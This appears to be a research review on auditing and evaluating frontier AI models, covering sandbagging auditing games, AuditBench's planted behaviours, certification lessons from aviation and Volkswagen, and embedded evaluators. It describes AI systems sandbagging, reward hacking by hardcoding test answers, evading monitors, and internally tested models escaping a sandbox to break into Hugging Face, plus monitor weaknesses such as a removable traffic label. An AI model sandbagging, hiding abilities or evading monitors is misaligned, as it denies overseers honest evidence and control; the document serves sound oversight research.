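To classify a model correctly, the auditors had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a benign model at most 50%. This rule probably made them state more extreme probabilities than they believed. They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

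Most of the early mistakes came from transcripts and prompting. An AI tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because it looked like a deliberately middling result. Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the auditors were 95% sure that it was sandbagging because they took it for a larger model and expected it to perform better.

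Prompting was no better at telling the models apart. The auditors tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any would get a model to show abilities it was hiding. Benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, and different models responded to different prompts.

The probes pointed to Cedar, which had high deception scores on many tasks, a pattern no other model showed as consistently. But double negatives in benign text also set off the probes, and the auditors could not establish what the probes were detecting, so they gave the results little weight. The probes also failed on Oak. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), describes this as a wider problem, with probes performing differently across models and often failing on new types of deception.

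### What one demonstration can do

Fine-tuning was the most useful tool in the game. The auditors took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar improved a great deal, even on tasks it had not practised. Training on one science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 percentage points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41.

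Fine-tuning misled the auditors about Oak. They had flagged Oak in the first phase, partly because a prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points. In the second phase, they did not have time to set up training on a hacking challenge. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's score, so they lowered their estimate from 93% to 49%. After the game, researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration and its score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have persuaded the auditors.

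A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers on the task demonstrated. It also raised the scores of some benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Keeping only the best version of each model probably adds to such gains, because it favours lucky results. Most models reached almost 100% on tic-tac-toe because the opponent always answered the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves.

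The size of an improvement doesn't show how much a model was holding back, either. Oak's password restored only 13 points, much less than Oak gained from training.

An assessor testing the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because they can fine-tune it on correct examples and see what it can do afterwards. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also points out that anyone with weight access can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning. This is probably the best reason to ask for the weights or a fine-tuning service when testing a claim about capability.

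This approach needs a correct demonstration of the task, which may not exist for open-ended work such as original research. Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations if someone can judge the results, but a model could deliberately avoid producing any good attempts for the training to reward. A model might also perform well in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

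### What one team's score is worth

Someone who flipped a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time. If the five verdicts were independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0.5% to 72% for one correct answer and from 5% to 85% for two. But the verdicts were not independent, because the same people made all of them with the same methods. The game shows that capable auditors with access to the weights can fail, but it does not give a detection rate.

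The score also depends heavily on the opponent. In a 40-hour trial game with simpler models, auditors using the same methods caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other, and made no false accusations.

Auditors did better still against models that had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The auditor relied on about 2,100 test transcripts from an automated agent and did not need interpretability tools.

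The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts until the human read the ones with the most worrying scores. This auditor does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result is weaker evidence of what an outsider would find. It does not contradict the UK result, because the two games differed both in the tools used and in how well the models hid their behaviour.

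### AuditBench and its AI auditor

Human auditors are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. The four versions of each behaviour differ in whether the model learned it from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in how strongly the model resists confessing.

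The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeds if a judge model marks any of them correct. This rule is generous, since nine false alarms for each correct finding would count against a real auditor. The agent investigated each model 16 times with every set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. These runs cover only 14 behaviours, so they provide much less evidence than 896 independent trials would.

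With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the three best tools, all black-box, it succeeded in 58.0% (text completion), 53.2% (user sampling) and 51.6% (prefilling), but only when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it succeeded in about 35% of runs with the same three tools. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available in this simpler form.

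The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and resisted confession less strongly, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models that resisted more strongly. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool differed between two of the planted behaviours. The first was scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. In one version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features related to regulation and AI governance, and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. The second was special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find it, but with assisted user sampling it did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.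 When the model wrote the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test next.

### Information that the auditor cannot use

A tool can reveal something relevant without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

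Other tools produced false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent's success rate with this tool was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a version of the steering tool with an improved honesty direction on the AuditBench models that had learned from documents. The agent found 83–91% of the behaviours with this version, 35–39% with the original tool and 42–44% without steering. White-box access had made the agent do worse, but the improved method made it roughly as good as the best black-box tool, although these were the easier models to audit. That black-box tool, assisted text completion, had scored 87% and 83% on the same models in the original study.

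AuditBench therefore supports only part of the argument for white-box access. Ordinary chat was not enough, as the agent failed in almost two thirds of runs with it. But most of the improvement came from better ways of sending text, which do not need the weights. The agent also could not fine-tune the models, search for inputs with gradients or read the training data, all of which Casper and colleagues consider important. The experiment tested one set of tools used by one fairly small model, and a more capable auditor might get more from them.

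### Models that state their reasons

Black-box audits are easier when a model writes down its reasons. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), using models that answer medical questions. They planted one of three biases in each model: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on their final answers, not on their reasoning.

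An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models, and a judge rated its description of each bias from 1 to 5. The researchers separately counted how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. Black-box audits therefore worked best on models that openly stated their bias.

White-box tools did not reliably make up the difference. All three the researchers tried (steering, a sparse autoencoder and a method that translates activations into words) helped find the racial bias, but steering lowered the auditor's score on the age bias, which was the hardest to find.

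This matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* adds that the company has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so its ability to evade monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The medical study suggests that today's white-box tools will make up for uninformative reasoning only some of the time.

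### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these experiments used planted behaviours because somebody has to know the right answer to mark the auditor's work. Natural flaws may be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short, narrow round of training, which can leave a distinct trace in the activations. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones.

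Planting can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang and colleagues found that some published test models had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. One group of these models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so auditors who asked for an explanation got none. An auditor who failed on such a model might have done better on a realistic one.

The effect does not always go in that direction. Among medical models with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias in both their reasoning and their activations. Among those with a gender bias, the models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less in their activations. These correlations do not establish a cause, but they make it hard to correct a detection rate for unrealistic test models.

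Some models may barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller language model than the one used for the main results. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The game counts it as a miss if an auditor reports that one of the other six behaves normally, even though the report may be nearly right.

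## How aviation and road-vehicle certification go beyond testing

In an auditing game, the auditor has to find the flaw in a finished model. Certifiers of aircraft and cars also test the finished product, but they usually examine how the manufacturer developed it and collect data on it after it enters service as well.

### Evidence about development

Life-critical aircraft software has to be far more reliable than any test can demonstrate, so regulators look for mistakes at each stage of its development. The usual guidance is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. The first version dates from 1982 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). A joint American and European committee finished the current version in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

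DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. Level E has no objectives, Level D has 26, and Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71. Holloway and Graydon, both at NASA, reconstructed the argument behind these objectives. At Level D, the developer must show that the software's requirements follow from those of the larger system, that the finished program meets them, and that the planning, record-keeping and quality control were good enough to justify confidence in these results. Level C adds evidence about the detailed design. Level B requires some of the checks to be done by people who didn't produce the work being checked.

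Suppose the software must warn the pilot when the landing gear is up below 500 feet. The developer links this requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: gear up at 400 feet (warning), gear down at 400 feet (no warning) and gear up at 600 feet (no warning). If a line of code never runs during the tests, the developer has to explain what it is for, which can expose functions that aren't in the requirements.

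These checks reveal very little about a neural network. A single simulated encounter runs every multiplication in an ACAS Xu network and usually both branches of the ReLU instruction, so the coverage report would show 100% after one test. No one can link a particular weight to a requirement, because the developer never chose that weight.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore extends the evidence to the data and the training. EASA (2026) explains that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Its name for the extended method is learning assurance. The developer goes through roughly these steps:

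1. Define the operating conditions and what the model must do in them.
2. Show that the data are correct and represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. Record the training method and the reasons for choosing it.
4. Test the trained model on the separate data and check that small disturbances do not change its output too much.
5. Repeat the checks on the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise arithmetic.

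The developer of a network that finds the runway in camera images can count the training and test images for each combination of weather and light. If there are none for snow at dusk, anyone reading the data records can see the gap. An assessor with only the finished network would have to think of snow at dusk on their own.

Formal methods can supply some of the evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with proofs if the method is sound. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. The properties included stability, meaning that a small sensor error must not change the estimate much. Under DO-178C, a developer who relies on the output of a tool, such as a verifier, without checking it must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it works.

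Most of the material on machine learning was still in draft in late 2026. A joint group of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is preparing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By late October 2026, the target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page was 31 December.

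| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Conventional airborne software | In use |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Proposal, with comments due by 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed rules, published in November 2025 |
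| ED-324/ARP6983 | Developing and assuring machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft |
| Study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning | Policies trained by reward | Draft, due in mid-2027 |

A manufacturer that wanted to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning would have no finished standard to follow. EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and described the paper as the last one planned under its current roadmap.

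### The Volkswagen emissions case

Car regulators used to rely heavily on measured results, and Volkswagen found a way to cheat the measurement. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met a limit on nitrogen oxide emissions. In the main test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's engine software recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully in the laboratory but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

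The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers were not looking for fraud. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, taking one to Seattle and back. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

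The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator then tested updated cars on its own laboratory schedule, which repeated one part of the standard test, and found that emissions rose as the run went on. The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat the tests. That software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

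Engineers caught Volkswagen's cheating by measuring the cars' emissions in normal use, without access to the code. Repeating the standard test would not have revealed it. American rules already required manufacturers to disclose any software that reduced the emission controls, but Volkswagen did not disclose its software. After the cheating was known, security researchers took apart the firmware and learned how it worked. The software compared the distance driven with stored profiles of the standard test schedules.

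Regulators made their tests harder to predict. Within days after the scandal broke, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions reasonably expected in normal driving, without saying which. The European Union was already preparing road tests with portable instruments. These became compulsory for new models in September 2017, although cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. From September 2020, the European Commission could also test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

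An evaluator of language models can copy the Californian method by running a familiar test well past its normal end, or by moving the test's tasks into an unfamiliar setting. The measurement is harder to copy, because a portable analyser detects nitrogen oxides whatever the engine software does, but a grader may not recognise a deceptive answer.

### Approving a driverless car

European rules for driverless cars combine several kinds of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force and covers driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in automated valet parking. The manufacturer has to show that the system does not increase the risk compared with a human driver, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The approval authority checks this in four ways:

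- **Safety-management audit.** The authority examines how the company designs, tests and updates its vehicles and how it follows up incidents. A certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.
- **Track tests.** In one test, a cyclist crosses the lane at 15 km/h. In another, the car ahead brakes hard until it stops. The authority also simulates faults in individual components.
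- **Road tests.** These cover junctions, roundabouts, road works and obedience to traffic rules.
- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer reports serious collisions without delay and certain other problems within a month. Every year it has to show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval.

The authority chooses the speeds, positions and road curvature for the tests, so the manufacturer cannot tune the car to one published schedule. Simulation can cover situations that are too difficult to stage, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulation matches physical tests, and approval cannot rest on simulation alone. Each approval identifies the software version, so the authority can tell whether later software is the version it assessed.

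Manufacturers keep their confidential safety analysis, but the authority can inspect it, for example at the company's engineering site. The authority therefore sees much more than a black-box assessor, though it only spot-checks the safety argument and does not repeat the whole analysis.

The EU also limits the number of driverless vehicles. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the exemptions that let them onto the market apply only up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The regulation adds the safety requirements that the Commission wanted in place before lifting this cap for valet parking. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 75 million miles. At that pace, they would take almost four years to drive the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and the cap limits the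 harm that a bad system can do in the meantime.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. They require an audited safety-management system, a safety case, credible test environments and monitoring after release. They also require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass marks.

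The two sets have different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind carmakers directly. According to the American road-safety agency NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start adopting such a regulation into its own rules, and can notify the forum if it decides not to.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists it as a draft and gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the article appeared. An older and narrower regulation, No. 157, already covers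 automated lane keeping with a driver ready to take over.

### The safety case and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, organises the whole assessment around a safety case. UL, a testing and standards organisation, first published the standard in 2020. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.

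Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian at 30 mph. The car travels 6.7 metres during its half-second reaction time and another 15 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The claim therefore holds only if the car always detects the pedestrian at least 22 metres away, and the evidence for that is test results on detection distance.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the argument still holds in use. Here the company would record how far away the car first detects each pedestrian. If the car sometimes detects pedestrians only at 18 metres on wet nights, the argument has failed, even if the car has not hit anyone. The company can then fix the problem before it causes a crash.

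The refund agent could have a safety case too. One claim might be that the payment tool rejects every refund without a matching order, and the tool's code could be the evidence. The number of refund attempts the tool blocks could be an indicator. If that number suddenly rises, the agent has become less reliable, even though the shop has lost no money yet.

### What an assessor could do without training internals

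Some of these methods need only the finished product, while others depend on records that the developer may keep back.

| Evidence | Can an assessor use it without training internals? |
|---|---|
| Track and road tests | Yes, with black-box access and control of the test conditions |
| Simulated faults | Yes, if the assessor can change sensor signals or disconnect components |
| Formal verification | Yes, with the weights |
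| In-service monitoring | Yes, if the operator shares its data or the assessor can measure the product in use |
| Safety-case review | Partly; the assessor can check the reasoning, but not evidence about how the policy was trained |
| Safety-management audit | Partly; interviews and incident records may be available, but not proof that the company followed its training procedures |
| Learning assurance | No, apart from new tests of the finished model |

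An outsider without access to training could therefore repeat most of what exposed Volkswagen, but could do little of what EASA proposes for machine learning. The difference matters most for rare failures, because gaps in the training data can point to a failure that road tests are unlikely to encounter.

Access to the weights alone may not be enough to explain a driving policy either. In October 2026, Japan proposed considering special requirements for systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists concerns about how such a model reaches decisions, whether anyone can reproduce its behaviour and how investigators would find the cause of an accident.

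### Whether process evidence works

Critics object that evidence about a company's process may show only that it did the paperwork. A company can hold every review and complete every form and still build something dangerous. Paperwork alone is less likely to produce a good measured outcome, such as a low number of crashes per million miles.

Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers behind the reconstruction of DO-178C, point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that none of the standard's requirements directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct. They found little compelling evidence that such standards work. Aviation software has an excellent record, but careful developers might be responsible for both the record and the good paperwork. They add that a standard that worked for older systems may not work for more autonomous ones.

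Software that meets its requirements can still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function relied on a single sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading. The software did what its designers had specified, but it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

However, the laboratory emissions test was an outcome test, and Volkswagen's cars passed it for years. The critics have a stronger case for outcomes measured in normal use, which are much harder to fake. But when a product's failure could kill hundreds of people, someone has to decide whether to certify it before those outcomes exist, so evidence about its development is worth having even though nobody has measured how much that evidence reduces the risk.

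Auditing a manufacturer's management system should add to the tests rather than replace them. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through such audits, partly to avoid special AI tests and new approvals when a manufacturer updates a model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would save a lot of repeated work. But a well-run company can still train a worse model, and under this scheme the first independent evidence of that might come from vehicles already on the road.

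## What outside evaluators of frontier models are given

An authority that approves a driverless car in the EU can inspect the manufacturer's safety analysis and choose the test conditions. Outside evaluators of frontier AI models have mostly had to accept whatever access the developer offered, often a few days of queries to a nearly finished model. This changed for some evaluators in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let them work inside the companies.

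### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale for describing what evaluators receive. They treat model access, information about the model, and time separately, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

In their scheme, black-box access can include querying intermediate checkpoints, reading the raw chain of thought, using a helpful-only version (one that does not refuse requests) and switching off the safety filters. Grey-box access includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and white-box access includes direct access to the filters. Casper and colleagues instead count fine-tuning as white-box access.

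The information evaluators receive covers training data, deployment settings, safeguards and the developer's own test results. At minimum, the developer only gives an assurance about its test results, as when OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones. A substantial disclosure adds the method, sample size and confidence intervals. A comprehensive one adds full reports and transcripts, which might show that a model failed a hacking test only because one of its tools had crashed.

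| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Proposed match in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

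Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a beginner make a nerve agent. An evaluator at AL1 can disprove this by getting useful instructions out of the model. Poor answers are weaker evidence for the claim, because the model may be holding back or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. At AL2, the evaluator can also train the model on correct examples, which restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. AL3 adds gradient searches and more interpretability tools, though such tools often failed to help the auditor in AuditBench.

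Output probabilities also make some measurements more precise. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, a score based on one sampled answer to each has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the probability of each correct answer gets exactly 50%. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first, because otherwise the probability depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

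### The EU Code and the AEF-1 standard

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, so a developer that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and must give those evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

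The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access in technical terms. It allows best practice, the state of the art or other, more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They expect the standards may change. Under the Code's wording, a developer could give evaluators of a much more capable model only AL1 access and still call it best practice.

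The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they rely on existing benchmarks and basic red teaming. These may reveal obvious problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model has none. Over four weeks, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested.

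AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing, so the access they need depends on the claim. Evaluators can test how often a model gives a forbidden answer by sending it queries, but they can't test what its activations represent with queries alone. The AI evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of the standard.

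### Access without a copy of the weights

Developers can offer deeper access without handing over the weights. With structured access, the evaluator sends instructions to an interface, which runs selected grey-box or white-box tools on the developer's servers and returns the results. For example, an evaluator could submit a probe for deception and receive its scores on 10,000 of the model's replies.

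The results can still reveal trade secrets. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects the full scores for 5,000 prompts can work out the length of the list, which reveals the width of the network. An interface that returns only a few scores makes this harder, but it also gives honest evaluators less information.

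Secure enclaves, the sealed areas of a processor that hardware attestation relies on, can protect both the model and the evaluator's tests. Charnock and colleagues note that current versions require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that they need to become more efficient for large computations.

A helpful-only model is technically simple to provide but dangerous if misused, because an evaluator could ask it to help with a real cyberattack. Logging and automatically expiring accounts reduce this risk. None of these interfaces shows how the developer trained the model or how its staff use it, unless the developer also supplies records.

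### Government testers and audit laws

The US and UK governments have their own testing bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) and the UK AI Security Institute. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both among the organisations it had worked with. It also said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as release candidates. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

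A tester can compare checkpoints to find that a behaviour appeared between two of them, but it is much harder to tell why without the training data and rewards. Government testers do not depend on the developer for income, but the UK institute's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that they can be just as short of time as private evaluators.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. It also requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with these requirements, not whether its models are safe. Anthropic, for instance, promises in its safety framework to have external parties run tests "as appropriate". A developer with that wording could presumably pass the audit with very few outside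 tests.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Officials can learn the developer's conclusions from this summary, but they can't learn from it whether an outsider would agree.

### Evaluators inside the company

The risk sometimes depends as much on the developer's monitoring and security as on the model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

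METR had already begun to examine companies as well as models. Its Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, which answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use and monitoring of AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals rather than tied to product releases. However, METR needed the developers' approval to publish their confidential information.

In March 2026, one METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describe three of the weaknesses the evaluator found:

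- The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and anyone could remove the label by changing one setting.
- A bug left subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts for itself, unmonitored.
- Simple tricks fooled the monitors reliably.

METR considered the labelling flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. One person's discoveries in three weeks are good evidence that an outsider can find faults the developer has missed, but the pilot covered only part of one company's monitoring, so it does not show how many faults remain.

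Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to combine direct tests of systems, conversations with staff and internal documents. Suppose a policy requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour. An evaluator can ask the staff whether they do, compare their answer with the alert log, and then trigger an alert to see what happens. A remote evaluator could request the log, but would have to trust the developer's copy.

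They would also like evaluators to be present continuously, as federal inspectors are at American nuclear plants and the largest banks. If visits are only occasional, a developer can invite evaluators when it expects a good result, or tidy up before a scheduled visit. A permanent team can follow changes as they happen and check whether the developer fixes the problems the team finds.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

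In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The agreements that followed differ considerably:

| Evaluator | People and duration | What they examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | The company's AI risks, starting with how much AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusions |
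| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and statements by employees need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

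The METR team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block the team's conclusions. METR can also disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's first report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

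OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, an interpretability company. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, read the model's recorded attempts at tasks and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. There is only a preliminary agreement for a further assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will study model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish findings.

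Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so that agreement clearly falls short. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

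The limits on publication could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo considers the right to describe such limits essential to the pilot.

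The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because a main argument for embedding is that dangerous behaviour may appear long before release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. The board committee will receive the full findings, but the public report cannot include that result if the internal model deceives its testers and the released models do not.

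### What independent evaluators ask for

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations signed an open letter on embedding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on their findings. The developer does not own or govern them, and they have no other significant business with it.
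- **Several organisations.** Different evaluators cover different risks and can publish their disagreements.
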